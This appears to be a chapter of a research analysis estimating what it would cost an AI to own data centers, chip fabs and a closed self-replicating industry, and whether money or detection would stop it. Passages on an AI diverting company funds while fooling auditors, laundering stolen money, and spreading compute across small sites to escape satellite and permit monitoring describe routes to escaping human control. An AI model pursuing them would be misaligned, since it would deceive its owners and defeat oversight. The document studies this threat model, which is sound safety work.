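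The third generation would have 90 percent of its electronics made on the Moon, the fourth 95 percent, the fifth 99 percent and the sixth 100 percent. The fourth would include lithography machines that run on chips from Earth. In the slower version of the plan, NASA would land 12 tonnes and end up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In the faster version, it would land 41 tonnes and end up with as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots.

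Electronics account for about 390 kilograms of the first generation, or 5 percent. At that ratio, 40,000 tonnes of equipment would contain 2,000 tonnes of electronics, almost 50 times the mass landed under the faster plan. This is why Metzger and colleagues insist on full closure, even though they postpone it.

But they chose the percentages as targets and did not calculate whether the machines could meet them. They also assumed that 3D printers would make 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, when commercial ones made 0.10–0.15. At that speed, a generation might take ten years instead of two. And they expected that robots would eventually build lithography machines "as easily as human workers build them on Earth," though ASML and China have found these machines difficult to build.

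The plan leaves out development costs. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that developing the industry and maintaining a human outpost would take less than 30 percent of the combined civil space budgets of the International Space Station partners. The outpost alone would take 22 percent.

### A printer that prints printers

RepRap is a 3D printer that makes plastic parts for more 3D printers. In May 2008, at the University of Bath in England, the first copy began working and made a part. The original printer had made 48 percent of the copy's parts, or 13 percent counting nuts, bolts and washers, according to Jones, Haufe and colleagues in *RepRap*. By mass the share was about 11 percent, since the plastic weighed roughly 1.5 kilograms and the whole machine 14. People bought the other parts and assembled the copy.

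*Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) suggests that a new design with three more tool heads could raise the 48 percent to 94 percent. The printer would still be unable to make its motors, its heating element and some of its electronics.

RepRap spread quickly despite its low closure. There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008 and about 2,500, counting close relatives, by October 2009, a doubling about every two months. The parts it could not make were cheap (all the materials for the first model cost about €500), and people wanted the printers enough to assemble them. An AI that can trade may likewise grow faster by buying its vitamin parts than by making them.

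The Global Village Construction Set is a plan for 50 machines, including tractors and 3D printers, that people could build from free designs. The work was about a third done in 2018, according to Open Source Ecology's *Machines*, and the group's *GVCS State of Completion* gives the end of 2028 as the completion date.

### How many people modern technology needs

Another way to estimate the smallest closed industry is to ask how few people could sustain modern technology. The science fiction writer Charles Stross guessed between 100 million and one billion, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). The upper figure is roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, Quiggin (2025) reached 600 million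 by adding together 400 million Americans, 100 million people abroad who make goods for them and 100 million who supply those workers.

Estimates for space are much lower. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong cites a SpaceX figure of one million people for a settlement. According to Metzger and colleagues, the physicist Gerard O'Neill estimated in the 1980s that an orbiting colony would need more than 10,000 people to be economic.

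The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 100,000, largely because they measure different things. O'Neill's colony could trade with Earth, while Stross's population would have to make everything. Quiggin describes an economy that already exists and supports a high standard of living, so his figure is closer to a sufficient population than to a minimum. People, including Cotra and Lee, also disagree about whether written records can replace living experts, a question that comes up in the comments on Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010).

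Some of these reasons disappear if the workers are copies of one AI. Stross's lower figure rests partly on the need to train new workers. In an example quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a niche with 500 experts has to train 20 new ones a year, and it needs teachers too. An AI would have to learn the job only once and could then copy the skill. A copy could also do a rare job for one hour a month without forgetting how. The AI would need no farms, schools, hospitals or pensions.

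The physical work would remain. If half of Quiggin's 600 million people have jobs, and a fifth of those jobs are in mining, manufacturing, energy and construction, that is 60 million workers. Fifteen million robots could replace them if each worked at human speed for four times as many hours. That is 15 times the reference base, but the estimate is probably too high because many of those workers make cars, homes and other goods for people. Copying an AI doesn't produce another grinder or furnace, so the industry's minimum size would depend mainly on how many different machines it needed and how small they could be.

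### A machine shop in a one-meter box

An ordinary machine shop can make nearly all the parts of its own machines, given steel and a machinist. Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, proposes putting a miniature machine shop in a metal shed a meter across and letting an AI run it. The system, which he calls an Autofac, would weigh 50 kilograms and copy itself in about five weeks.

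Feynman starts from an estimate that one machinist would need a year to build a full-sized shop. Shrinking everything to a fifth of its size cuts the time to a fifth, because a tool moving at the same speed has a fifth as far to go. Working around the clock cuts it to a quarter of that. Feynman then doubles the result because robots are clumsy:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year

At that rate, one Autofac would become about 1,000 in a year and a billion in three.

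The weakest estimate is that a machinist would need a year to make the machines. Feynman based this on the assumption that their price, minus the cost of the steel, was all labor, and a machinist he asked agreed with the result. But specialized factories make those machines in quantity, and someone making a single copy with general-purpose tools would take longer. If the work took five years, the Autofac would need six months to double. The AI would also have to handle constant small problems. Another commenter's former employer had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining, and still needed people between runs of six hours or more.

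Cutting, drilling and assembly get faster at a smaller scale but must be more precise. A joint that tolerates an error of 10 micrometers at full size tolerates only 2 micrometers at a fifth of the size. Motors are harder to shrink, so they would take up a larger share of the machine.

Small furnaces lose heat much faster than large ones because they have more surface for each kilogram of metal. A furnace a fifth as wide has five times as much. Feynman guesses that a steel mill should melt at least a cubic meter at a time, and that one such mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. This minimum may be too cautious, since the NASA team based its furnaces on a design that held only 5 kilograms, but small batches waste energy.

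Chipmaking gains almost nothing from smaller equipment. A film a few nanometers thick takes as long to grow in a small chamber as in a large one, and the chip still needs hundreds of steps. The mirrors in a smaller EUV machine would have to be just as smooth, because the wavelength of the light stays the same.

Feynman's Autofac does not make its own chips. Each copy needs a one-kilogram "starter pack" of electronics, copper wire, abrasives and other parts that it cannot make from steel. Even if a pack cost only $100, a billion of them would cost $100 billion. Most of the AI that controls the Autofac runs in a remote data center. An AI on its own would have to copy that data center too, so its smallest closed industry would have to include the plants that make AI chips.

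## The total bill compared with the money available

At the scale of the reference base, owned sites would cost about $81 billion at 2026 prices and own production about $121 billion. A closed industry would cost between $150 billion and $1 trillion. Several companies already raise or spend sums this large in a year. An AI that had to steal the money could afford only a much smaller version, and one that had to spend it in secret would struggle to build even that.

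### Adding up the reference base

Each level in the table includes the one before it. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt data center | 35 | 40 | 47 |
| Power plant | 4 | 11 | 25 |
| One million robots | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Total for owned sites | 49 | 81 | 172 |
| AI chips it no longer has to buy | −13 | −15 | −18 |
| Processor fab | 25 | 30 | 35 |
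| Memory fab and packaging plant | 19 | 20 | 22 |
| Factories for robots and their parts | 2 | 5 | 75 |
| Total for own production | 82 | 121 | 286 |
| Suppliers' margin it no longer has to pay | −17 | −19 | −21 |
| Solar power instead of gas | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ability to make lithography machines | 22 | 54 | 71 |
| Ability to make other chipmaking machines | 37 | 90 | 118 |
| Mines and refineries | 10 | 20 | 80 |
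| Total for a closed industry, priced items only | 141 | 266 | 534 |

The low price for a data center is close to that of the cheapest design in an October study by Bernstein, which put the cost of a gigawatt at $34.6–39.5 billion, depending on the chips (东方财富网, *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本*, 2026). Epoch AI's cost model assumes grid power, so adding a separate power plant does not double-count anything. The low column includes a gas plant, the middle column the smaller solar farm, and the high column the larger one.

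Robots cost $10,000 each in the low column, $30,000 in the middle column and $100,000 in the high column. In the low and middle columns, the robot factories make 200,000 robots a year, so the fleet of one million takes five years to build. In the high column, they make the whole fleet in one year.

An AI that makes its own chips does not have to buy them, so the table subtracts the chips' share of the data center's price, which is about 40 percent. It then adds back $1 billion for making the 225,000 wafers, at a guess of $5,000 each for materials, power and other running costs. The AI would still have to buy some chips in the years before its fab was ready, so it would save less than this at first.

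The same problem arises with chipmaking machines. ASML's machines sell for about twice what they cost to make, and the difference covers research, overheads and profit. A closed industry pays for research separately, so the table subtracts half the price of the machines in its chip factories. A robot's price also includes a little of the cost of the factory that made it, but correcting for that would lower the middle totals by less than $3 billion.

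For owned sites, the data center makes up half the middle total, and uncertainty about robots accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gap between the low and high totals. For own production, chip factories are the largest item in the middle column, at $50 billion. For a closed industry, the largest item is the ability to make chipmaking machines, at $144 billion, or more than half the total.

These are one-time costs. If computers and robots both last five years, replacing them costs another $11 billion a year at the middle prices.

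The total also depends on the size of the reference base. Data centers and robots cost roughly as much per unit in small numbers as in large ones, so a system with 10 megawatts and 10,000 robots could have its own sites for about $800 million. Chip factories are harder to scale down, and if the same system needed full-sized ones, its own production would cost about $51 billion. A small system might also grow. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

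### Why a closed industry has no single price

The $141–534 billion estimate covers only the items with a rough price. It leaves out the factories that make solar panels, batteries, transformers, pumps, machine tools and process chemicals, along with the power all these plants would use. Nobody has listed every part such an industry would need.

The cost of even the priced items depends on how much the AI already knows. ASML and its suppliers have plant worth about $21 billion. If the other four large machine makers have the same ratio of plant to research, the plant of the whole group is worth about $55 billion. An AI that obtained all the designs and know-how for free would pay only for that plant and not for research, which would lower the middle total from $266 billion to $177 billion. An AI that had to repeat failed experiments could pay far more than the total in the high column.

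The $1 trillion estimate for regional self-sufficiency in chips is a reasonable upper bound on the total cost. It covers only chips, but far more of them than a small industry would need. Doubling the total of the high column to allow for unpriced items gives a similar figure, $1.1 trillion.

The physical assets of the whole American economy set a ceiling on the cost, far above what an AI would need. According to FRED's *All Domestic Sectors; Nonresidential Structures, Equipment, and Intellectual Property Products* (2026), the country's fixed assets other than housing were worth $59.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Subtracting the $7.7 trillion of intellectual property listed in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) leaves about $52 trillion of buildings, roads, machines and other physical assets, almost 100 times the high column. But this includes shops, offices,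 schools and hospitals, and it serves more than 300 million people. Equipment of every kind is worth only $11.3 trillion. The ceiling isn't strict, since the United States imports many of its machines and materials.

### What companies raise and spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon's share, $220 billion, would pay for own production at the middle price and leave almost $100 billion.

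Some of these companies could spend more if their suppliers delivered faster. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its spending plans by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late. The four largest spenders still invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic earn much less but have made spending commitments on the same scale. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of September, and in July it reportedly had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic's stock market filing lists $630 billion of computing contracts (Tully, 2026). Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $46 billion a year. Each company had committed to spend more than 13 times its annual revenue, though over several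 years.

Most of Anthropic's spending would not give it sites of its own, because it rents its computers. Its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, though it has begun to buy the chips for some data centers that other companies operate. Anthropic could afford to own much more, since it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares to the public in November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and that amount is almost exactly the middle price of owned sites.

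OpenAI raised even more in private funding. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) announced in February that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank were investing a total of $110 billion, and the company's March funding round came to $122 billion.

The next table compares some of these sums with the $121 billion for own production. Xinhua reported Nvidia's revenue in November 2026. The last two figures, for Norway's sovereign wealth fund (the world's largest) and world investment, are approximate. World investment is about a quarter of the world's yearly output of around $120 trillion.

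| Money | Amount | Multiple of $121 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share sale | $81.3 billion | 0.7 |
| Nvidia's revenue in one quarter | $115.8 billion | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's March funding round | $122 billion | 1.0 |
| Amazon's 2026 capital expenditure | $220 billion | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's computing contracts | $630 billion | 5.2 |
| OpenAI's chip and data center commitments | Over $665 billion | 5.5 |
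| Capital expenditure of the five companies | Up to $828 billion | 6.8 |
| Norway's sovereign wealth fund | $2 trillion | 17 |
| World investment in one year | $30 trillion | 250 |

Thieves and fraudsters take much smaller sums. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, one of the largest thefts ever. Bernard Madoff's fraud cost investors roughly $20 billion of their deposits over several decades.

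The companies can't spend freely, because investors expect a return. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five companies spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value on October 30, partly in response to the five companies' spending. Some of the investment in the table also overlaps. When Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI rents computers with Nvidia chips, part of the same money appears as fundraising, capital expenditure and revenue.

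### What "financially infeasible" can mean

A project might be financially infeasible because it costs more money than exists, more than one actor can raise, or more than anyone can spend unnoticed. People who say that an AI could not afford its own industry often don't specify which of these they mean.

| | More than exists? | More than one actor can raise? | More than anyone can spend unnoticed? |
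|---|---|---|---|
| Owned sites | No | No | Yes at one gigawatt, perhaps not at 10 megawatts |
| Own production | No | No | Yes |
| Closed industry | No | Not for a large government, but probably for a company | Yes, apart from some laboratories |

Even $1 trillion is only about 3 percent of what the world invests in a year. The value of American fixed assets other than housing rose by $3.2 trillion in the year to March 2026, partly because of inflation. That increase is about six times the high total for a closed industry.

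Whether anyone would pay for the plant depends on who wants it and why. Amazon could cover the high total for a closed industry with about two and a half years of its current capital expenditure, but its shareholders would have no reason to allow it. The reference fab needs seven EUV machines, which cost about $1.9 billion, and learning to make them would cost around $54 billion. No company would pay that to avoid buying them, but a government that feared losing access to them might, as China has. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense, so it could afford any total in the range if it spread the cost over several years.

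Owned sites and in-house production are different because they can make money. If an AI ran them well, its owners would have reason to build more, but an AI without customers could not raise money this way.

This weakens the argument that cost protects people. An AI without government backing probably could not raise that much money while people opposed it, but its owners might have no reason to oppose it.

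An AI might instead divert money from companies that trusted it. If it took 1 percent of the five companies' combined capital expenditure, it would get about $8.3 billion a year. At that rate, it would take about ten years to pay for its own sites and about fifteen to pay for its own production. But $8.3 billion would not cover the $11 billion a year needed to replace worn-out computers and robots. The AI would also have to fool the auditors of all five companies throughout.

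A theft the size of the Bybit hack could in theory pay for the 10-megawatt version, but the AI would still have to launder the money and find sellers. Ten thousand humanoids would be about 15 percent of the world's likely output in 2026, so a single buyer buying that many would attract attention. No humanoid on sale today can run a site without people.

### Hiding a gigawatt

Large data centers are hard to hide because their computers give off so much heat. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how Epoch AI finds and measures chillers and cooling towers in satellite images to estimate how much power a site can use, then checks the results against permits and company statements. The first 13 sites Epoch AI tracked, all in the United States, held about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

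These sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, which gives outsiders time to notice them. Epoch AI uses air, water and building permits, which show a site only at certain moments, so a site's capacity may already be 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts by the time the records show that it has passed one. The data covers only American sites that a company has confirmed or that other strong evidence links to AI.

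An AI could spread the same computers over a hundred ordinary 10-megawatt buildings, each of which would cost about $400 million and look like many other data centers. The purchases would be harder to disguise, because Nvidia's sales staff would want to know who was ordering so many chips. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to hold the equivalent of 1.4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 9 percent of all the AI computing power delivered by late 2025.

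Fabs are even easier to trace. The reference fab would need about one-seventh as many EUV machines as ASML sold in 2025. ASML supports its machines after selling them, so it would know who had ordered them and where they were. The builder would also need permits, a large supply of power and water, and thousands of construction workers for several years. Terafab's application for a tax break made public the types of equipment it plans to install.

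A laboratory is much easier to hide. The team in Shenzhen finished its EUV prototype months before Reuters described the project, though a government helped keep it secret. Robot factories would also attract little attention, since they are cheap and contain mostly ordinary assembly equipment.

Satellite images and permits can show a data center's location and size, but not whether its owners still control the AI inside. An AI could build and run such sites in public if companies had asked it to.

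Outsiders who notice a site may not be able to stop it. When the NAACP sued over the turbines at Southaven, the federal government sided with xAI. Noticing a site would protect people only if they also recognized the danger and could still shut the site down.

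## A model of a fully automated US economy

In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double every nine to fourteen months. At that pace, an automated industrial base that started at $100 billion would match all the factories, roads and machines in the United States within about a decade, and its builder would have to pay only for the initial $100 billion. The estimate is reasonable for a whole economy, but a base that small would lack many of the industries the estimate assumes.

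### Input-output tables

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder, the projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

Suppose an economy has only two industries, steel and machines, and robots do all the work for free. Making a dollar of machines uses up 50 cents of steel. A steelworks needs $2 of machines for each dollar of steel it makes in a year, and a machine factory needs $1 for each dollar of machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

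| | Steel | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | $50 million | $100 million |
| Steel used up | None | $50 million |
| Machines in place | $100 million | $100 million |
| Machines worn out in a year | $10 million | $10 million |

The factories make $100 million of machines a year. Replacing worn-out machines takes $20 million, which leaves $80 million to add to the $200 million already in place. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 40 percent a year and, with continuous compounding, doubles in about 21 months. If people took half the new machines for their own use, only $30 million would be left for growth, and the rate would fall to 15 percent.

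The same accounting works for any number of industries:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c + e

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out plant, and B(dx/dt) is the new plant they need to raise output. The last two terms are household consumption and exports. Binder sets both to zero and has every industry grow at the same rate, g, which turns the equation into:

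x = (A + D + gB)x

Only one value of g gives every industry a positive output, and it is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain. In the example it is 0.4. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, or about 0.69 ÷ g.

### Doubling in nine to fourteen months

Binder uses the US government's tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and adds one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centers. Robots cost $30,000 each, the same as the middle price in the reference base. A robot that works all 8,760 hours of the year replaces about $260,000 of labor at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Lee's robot, which breaks after a week, would not pay for itself unless repairs were cheap.

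For computing, Binder relies on an estimate that matching a human brain takes about a thousand trillion calculations a second. By that estimate, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data center, could replace more than 100 workers. The brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. But even if robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.46, a doubling time of 18 months. These costs have a limited effect because robots and data centers make up only about 2 percent of the output of the fastest-growing economy. Construction and machinery make up more than a third, and machinery's share is 16 times what it is today.

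The next table adds the costs one at a time.

| Costs included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labor | 0.85–1.38 | 6–10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79–1.26 | 7–11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70–1.20 | 7–12 months |
| Time to build and install plant | 0.59–0.95 | 9–14 months |
| Goods for people to consume | 0.32–0.57 | 15–26 months |

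At the lower rates, factories run day and night, as in wartime, but stop for maintenance, while at the higher rates they never stop, which Binder treats as a theoretical limit. An automated economy would probably fall between the two. The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save, which need not apply to an AI with no people to support.

Less detailed tables for other rich countries give similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on something peculiar to American industry. Germany has the lowest rate, 0.39 before adding the cost of robots.

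### Mines, electricity and slow construction

Fast growth would use up the best ore. Binder tested how this would affect growth by raising the amount of plant that mines and wells need for the same output. Doubling it for all mining, including oil and gas, cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70, and multiplying it by ten cut the rate to 0.32. Oil and gas caused most of the fall. When Binder multiplied the plant by ten only for copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines, the rate fell to 0.77.

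Copper is the bulk metal most likely to cause trouble. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would require mining about as much again. The marginal ore would then contain about 0.37 percent copper instead of 0.5 percent. Mines would have to process more rock for each tonne of metal, so they would need about 1.4 times as much plant. Aluminum could replace copper in most wiring, though the cables would be thicker.

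Oil would run short much sooner. About half of all recoverable oil is already gone, and Binder calculates that the rest could not support a world economy five times as large as today's. Powering everything with solar panels and four-hour batteries at projected 2030 costs would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and nuclear power would lower it to 0.50. The economy would then double in 18 months with solar or 17 months with nuclear, not counting construction delays.

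The solar result is probably too optimistic. Four hours of storage can't run a factory through the night, and the smaller solar farm described earlier needed 17 hours of storage even though its data center slowed down in winter. Running factories only in daylight would require fewer batteries but would lose much of the gain from working around the clock.

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy because they tie up capital that could otherwise be growing. At a growth rate of 0.8, money tied up for two years could have grown fivefold. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average wait is about half the construction time because builders install much of the material near the end, so six months allows for year-long projects.

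Many of the plants described earlier take much longer to build; TSMC's first fab in Arizona took three and a half years. But if the average wait were two years for all buildings and six months for all equipment, the growth rate before including the extra mining costs would still be 0.46. Slow construction could therefore add several months to the doubling time, but it would not bring growth down to today's rates.

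### Starting from today's economy

The United States could not reach these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder modeled the change with a simpler table of 71 industries, holding consumption at its current level. Machinery and metal production could double within months, but electricity and other utilities would take four to five years with realistic saving and construction delays. The second doubling would take about half as long as the first.

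Binder also tested whether tearing down existing buildings and reusing their parts would help. Even if builders could recover everything, this would save at most a few months. Most existing plant makes things people need, and much of the rest is housing. An AI that did not care about people's living standards could free more of these assets, but the housing would still be of little use for building factories.

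In another calculation, investors put a fixed share of US output into a separate automated industry each year. The automated industry would match the rest of the economy in about five years if that share were 13 percent, roughly what the country now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it were 0.1 percent. The difference is only seven years because growth from reinvestment soon exceeds the money from outside.

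### Cheaper buildings, older methods and short-lived solar panels

American production methods suit an economy in which labor is expensive and people have to be on site. Without people, companies would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. In a version of Binder's model with more detailed construction delays, removing such things and using AI to speed up construction would together raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

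Other changes could raise the growth rate further. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, so builders would choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner. They might also return to some older methods. A 1947 steel mill employed more workers but needed less capital per tonne of steel, which makes it the better choice if robots are cheap. With all these changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1–2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

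These gains are less certain than the original result. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated the limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could get, without basing them on measurements. The old methods are also hard to compare with new ones because many products have changed since 1947.

Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how fast an energy system could copy itself with technology that might take decades to develop. An energy system can't double faster than it produces the energy needed to build another one. In Binder's model, today's solar plants take about a year and a half to produce that much energy, while most other industries could replace themselves in a few weeks if they had enough inputs. Binder therefore designs a solar power system that lasts only one year and uses as little material as possible. Including storage and 1,000 kilometers of transmission lines,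 it would generate the energy needed to build it in about ten days. Allowing for the factories that make it and the time to build them, it could double in about 16 days.

That doesn't mean the whole economy could double in 16 days. Making energy free in Binder's model of current technology raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel become the limits. Binder also concedes that robots and chips have longer supply chains, which could slow growth. The solar design suggests that energy would not be a permanent limit, but it is weaker evidence that anything else could grow so quickly.

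### How much of the work needs hands

All the growth rates depend on the assumption that machines can replace every worker. Binder used a US government database of job tasks to check what this would require in the industries that a self-copying economy needs.

| Kind of task | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| Office work an AI could do remotely, or work no longer needed | More than half |
| Operating vehicles and other machines | 6% |
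| Reading instruments and inspecting things | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

Half of the manual work takes place in factories, where the owner can arrange everything to suit the machines. Another 32 percent is outdoors, mostly in construction and similar trades. The remaining 18 percent, or about 6 percent of all labor, is installation, maintenance and repair. Binder considers this the hardest part, because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places.

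Binder guesses that today's hardware could not do a few percent of tasks, even if AI controlled it as well as a person could. Examples include threading flexible cables and tightening a fastener that a worker can feel but not see. New plants could avoid many of these tasks, for instance by using modules that slide into place and connect themselves.

Those few percent of tasks would hardly slow an economy that still had people in it. Binder points out that if people had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. But an AI operating without people would have nobody to do those tasks, and a plant can stop for lack of a single repair. The result therefore makes fast growth plausible but leaves some doubt about full independence.

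### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar growth rate a year earlier in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They divide the process into three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers, and the automated factories copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology.
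3. Very small machines build things with great precision and eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The first stage resembles Cotra's idea of unskilled workers who follow an AI's instructions through an earpiece. This stage would not make an AI independent, but the workers could build much of the plant that the second stage requires. Growth in the first stage would eventually stop because there are only so many people to direct.

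Davidson and Hadshar expect the second stage to give way to faster growth partly because of experience curves, the tendency of costs to fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings would take six and a half years instead of ten, and output would be about 1,000 times as large. They also cite organisms that copy themselves in hours or days as evidence for the third stage.

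Binder leaves out this kind of improvement, at least in the basic model, and includes poorer ores, construction delays and consumption, which all slow growth. The two approaches still agree on roughly a year for factories that use current technology. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because both approaches assume full automation and Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's series.

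Estimates of a tenfold or faster expansion differ from standard economic forecasts mainly because they assume full automation. Economists who expect AI to add a percentage point or two to growth usually assume that people will still do much of the work. Once machines can build more robot workers, growth is limited by how fast existing factories and equipment can produce new ones.

### What a $100 billion seed could become

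The cost of the reference base came from adding up the prices of everything in it. An industry that reinvests its output doesn't need that much money at the start. If it grows at rate g, the time to get from a seed to a target size is:

time = ln(target ÷ seed) ÷ g

The physical assets of the American economy, apart from housing, are worth about $50 trillion, or 500 times as much as a $100 billion seed. At Binder's rate of 0.59, the seed would reach that size in about 10.5 years (ln 500 ÷ 0.59). At 0.95, it would take 6.5 years.

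| Seed | Time to $50 trillion at 0.59 | Time to $50 trillion at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 14.4 years | 9.0 years |
| $100 billion | 10.5 years | 6.5 years |
| $1 trillion | 6.6 years | 4.1 years |

A seed one-tenth the size takes only 2.4 to 3.9 years longer. The earlier estimates put a closed industry at no more than about $1 trillion, so an AI would not need $50 trillion of industry to be independent. A $100 billion seed would reach $1 trillion in four years at the lower rate.

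If the industry could grow from a seed costing about $100 billion, money would be a weak barrier, because several companies already raise or spend about that much in a year. Anyone arguing that an AI could not raise enough money to build its own industry would have to argue that nobody would fund the seed.

The estimated times depend on the growth rate. At the solar-powered rate of 0.45, the seed would take about 14 years to reach $50 trillion, even without construction delays. If it had to supply people with goods and grew at 0.32, it would take more than 19 years.

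### From a whole economy to a small seed

Binder's equation sets no minimum size for an economy. One a thousandth as large as the United States would have a thousandth as much of everything and grow at the same rate, but real plants can't be scaled down that way. Electronics account for 6.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy. The same share of a $100 billion seed would be $6.4 billion, about a fifth of the price of the reference fab. The same problem would affect steel mills, refineries and many other plants. Even the lowest estimate for a closed industry, which covers only the items with a rough price, was $141 billion.

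The seed could start smaller if it imported the parts it couldn't make, but someone would then have to pay for the imports too. If imports made up 5 percent of the value of its new plant, growing to $50 trillion would take $2.5 trillion of imports, 25 times the price of the seed. An industry that traded with people could pay for these imports by selling some of its output.

The United States also imports many of the machines in its factories. Binder assumes a closed economy, so if an American fab uses a Dutch lithography machine, the model in effect treats it as a machine that American companies could make with their usual equipment. The tables describe 2017, before chipmakers used EUV machines in mass production, so they don't record what it takes to make today's AI chips.

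The model also leaves out research, because Binder counts buildings and equipment as capital but not intellectual property. That makes sense for an economy whose companies already know how to make everything they use. For lithography machines, research accounted for about 70 percent of the cost of reproducing ASML and its suppliers. A seed without their designs and know-how would have to include the cost of that research or copy existing machines slowly and with many failures.

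Industry averages can also hide dependence on a single supplier. Zeiss's mirrors are a tiny part of the optical industry's output, so a shortage of them would barely change the model's results, but no EUV machine can work without them. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* suggests that even very capable AI with robot bodies might speed up growth in chip production by only 20 to 30 percent over the next two or three years. It cites ASML's monopoly and the need to run real wafers to find out why chips fail. A wafer spends about three months in a fab, so an engineer who needs each result before trying the next idea gets about four attempts a year.

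Binder answered a similar objection in a comment under the name djbinder. Binder argued that chips, even if expensive, are only a small part of the plant an automated economy needs, and that the economy can make up for a slow supplier by building more of that supplier's capacity in advance. The model's maximum rate is how fast industry could grow once it had the right mix of plants, which Binder distinguishes from how fast it could grow starting with what exists today. But Binder acknowledged that a semiconductor bottleneck might be hidden within a larger industry.

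The reply is convincing for an economy that already has many factories making mirrors and lithography machines, but less so for the first few doublings. An industry that started with the reference fab's seven EUV machines and doubled its stock every year would need seven more in the first year, then 14, 28 and 56. ASML sold fewer than 56 EUV machines to all its customers in 2025, and at its planned rate of expansion, it would take more than two and a half years to double its capacity.

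The industry could keep growing for a while with fewer new chips by using older chips in robots and machines, running more efficient software, and keeping its data centers small. Since AI chips are a small part of an automated economy by cost, their production could at first grow more slowly than that of steel and machinery. Eventually the industry would need its own lithography machines or a way to make chips without them, and the time to develop either doesn't depend on how fast the industry can build more steel mills.

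### Assuming that nobody objects

Binder's rates describe what is physically possible once AI can do the work and its owners want to build. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder from Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks the series shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is. That fairly describes the calculation, which can show that a lack of workers or raw materials would not stop growth, but not whether robots will become good enough or governments will allow them.

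Binder argues that governments would find it hard to refuse automated factories. If one American state banned them, companies would build them in another, and if the United States banned them, China could end up with a far larger industrial base. In the interview, published as Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder also discusses why competition would make it hard for countries to keep growth low. The argument is strong when people expect to profit from the factories and believe they control them. Competition would not help an AI that governments had recognized as hostile, because rival countries would share a reason to stop it.

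Opponents could also attack the industry as it grows. At a growth rate of 0.59, industry becomes 80 percent larger in a year, so opponents would have to destroy about 45 percent of it at the end of each year to keep it from growing. They would need to destroy far less if they could hit the only plant that made an essential part. A small seed would have many such plants because it could not afford a second plant for every part.

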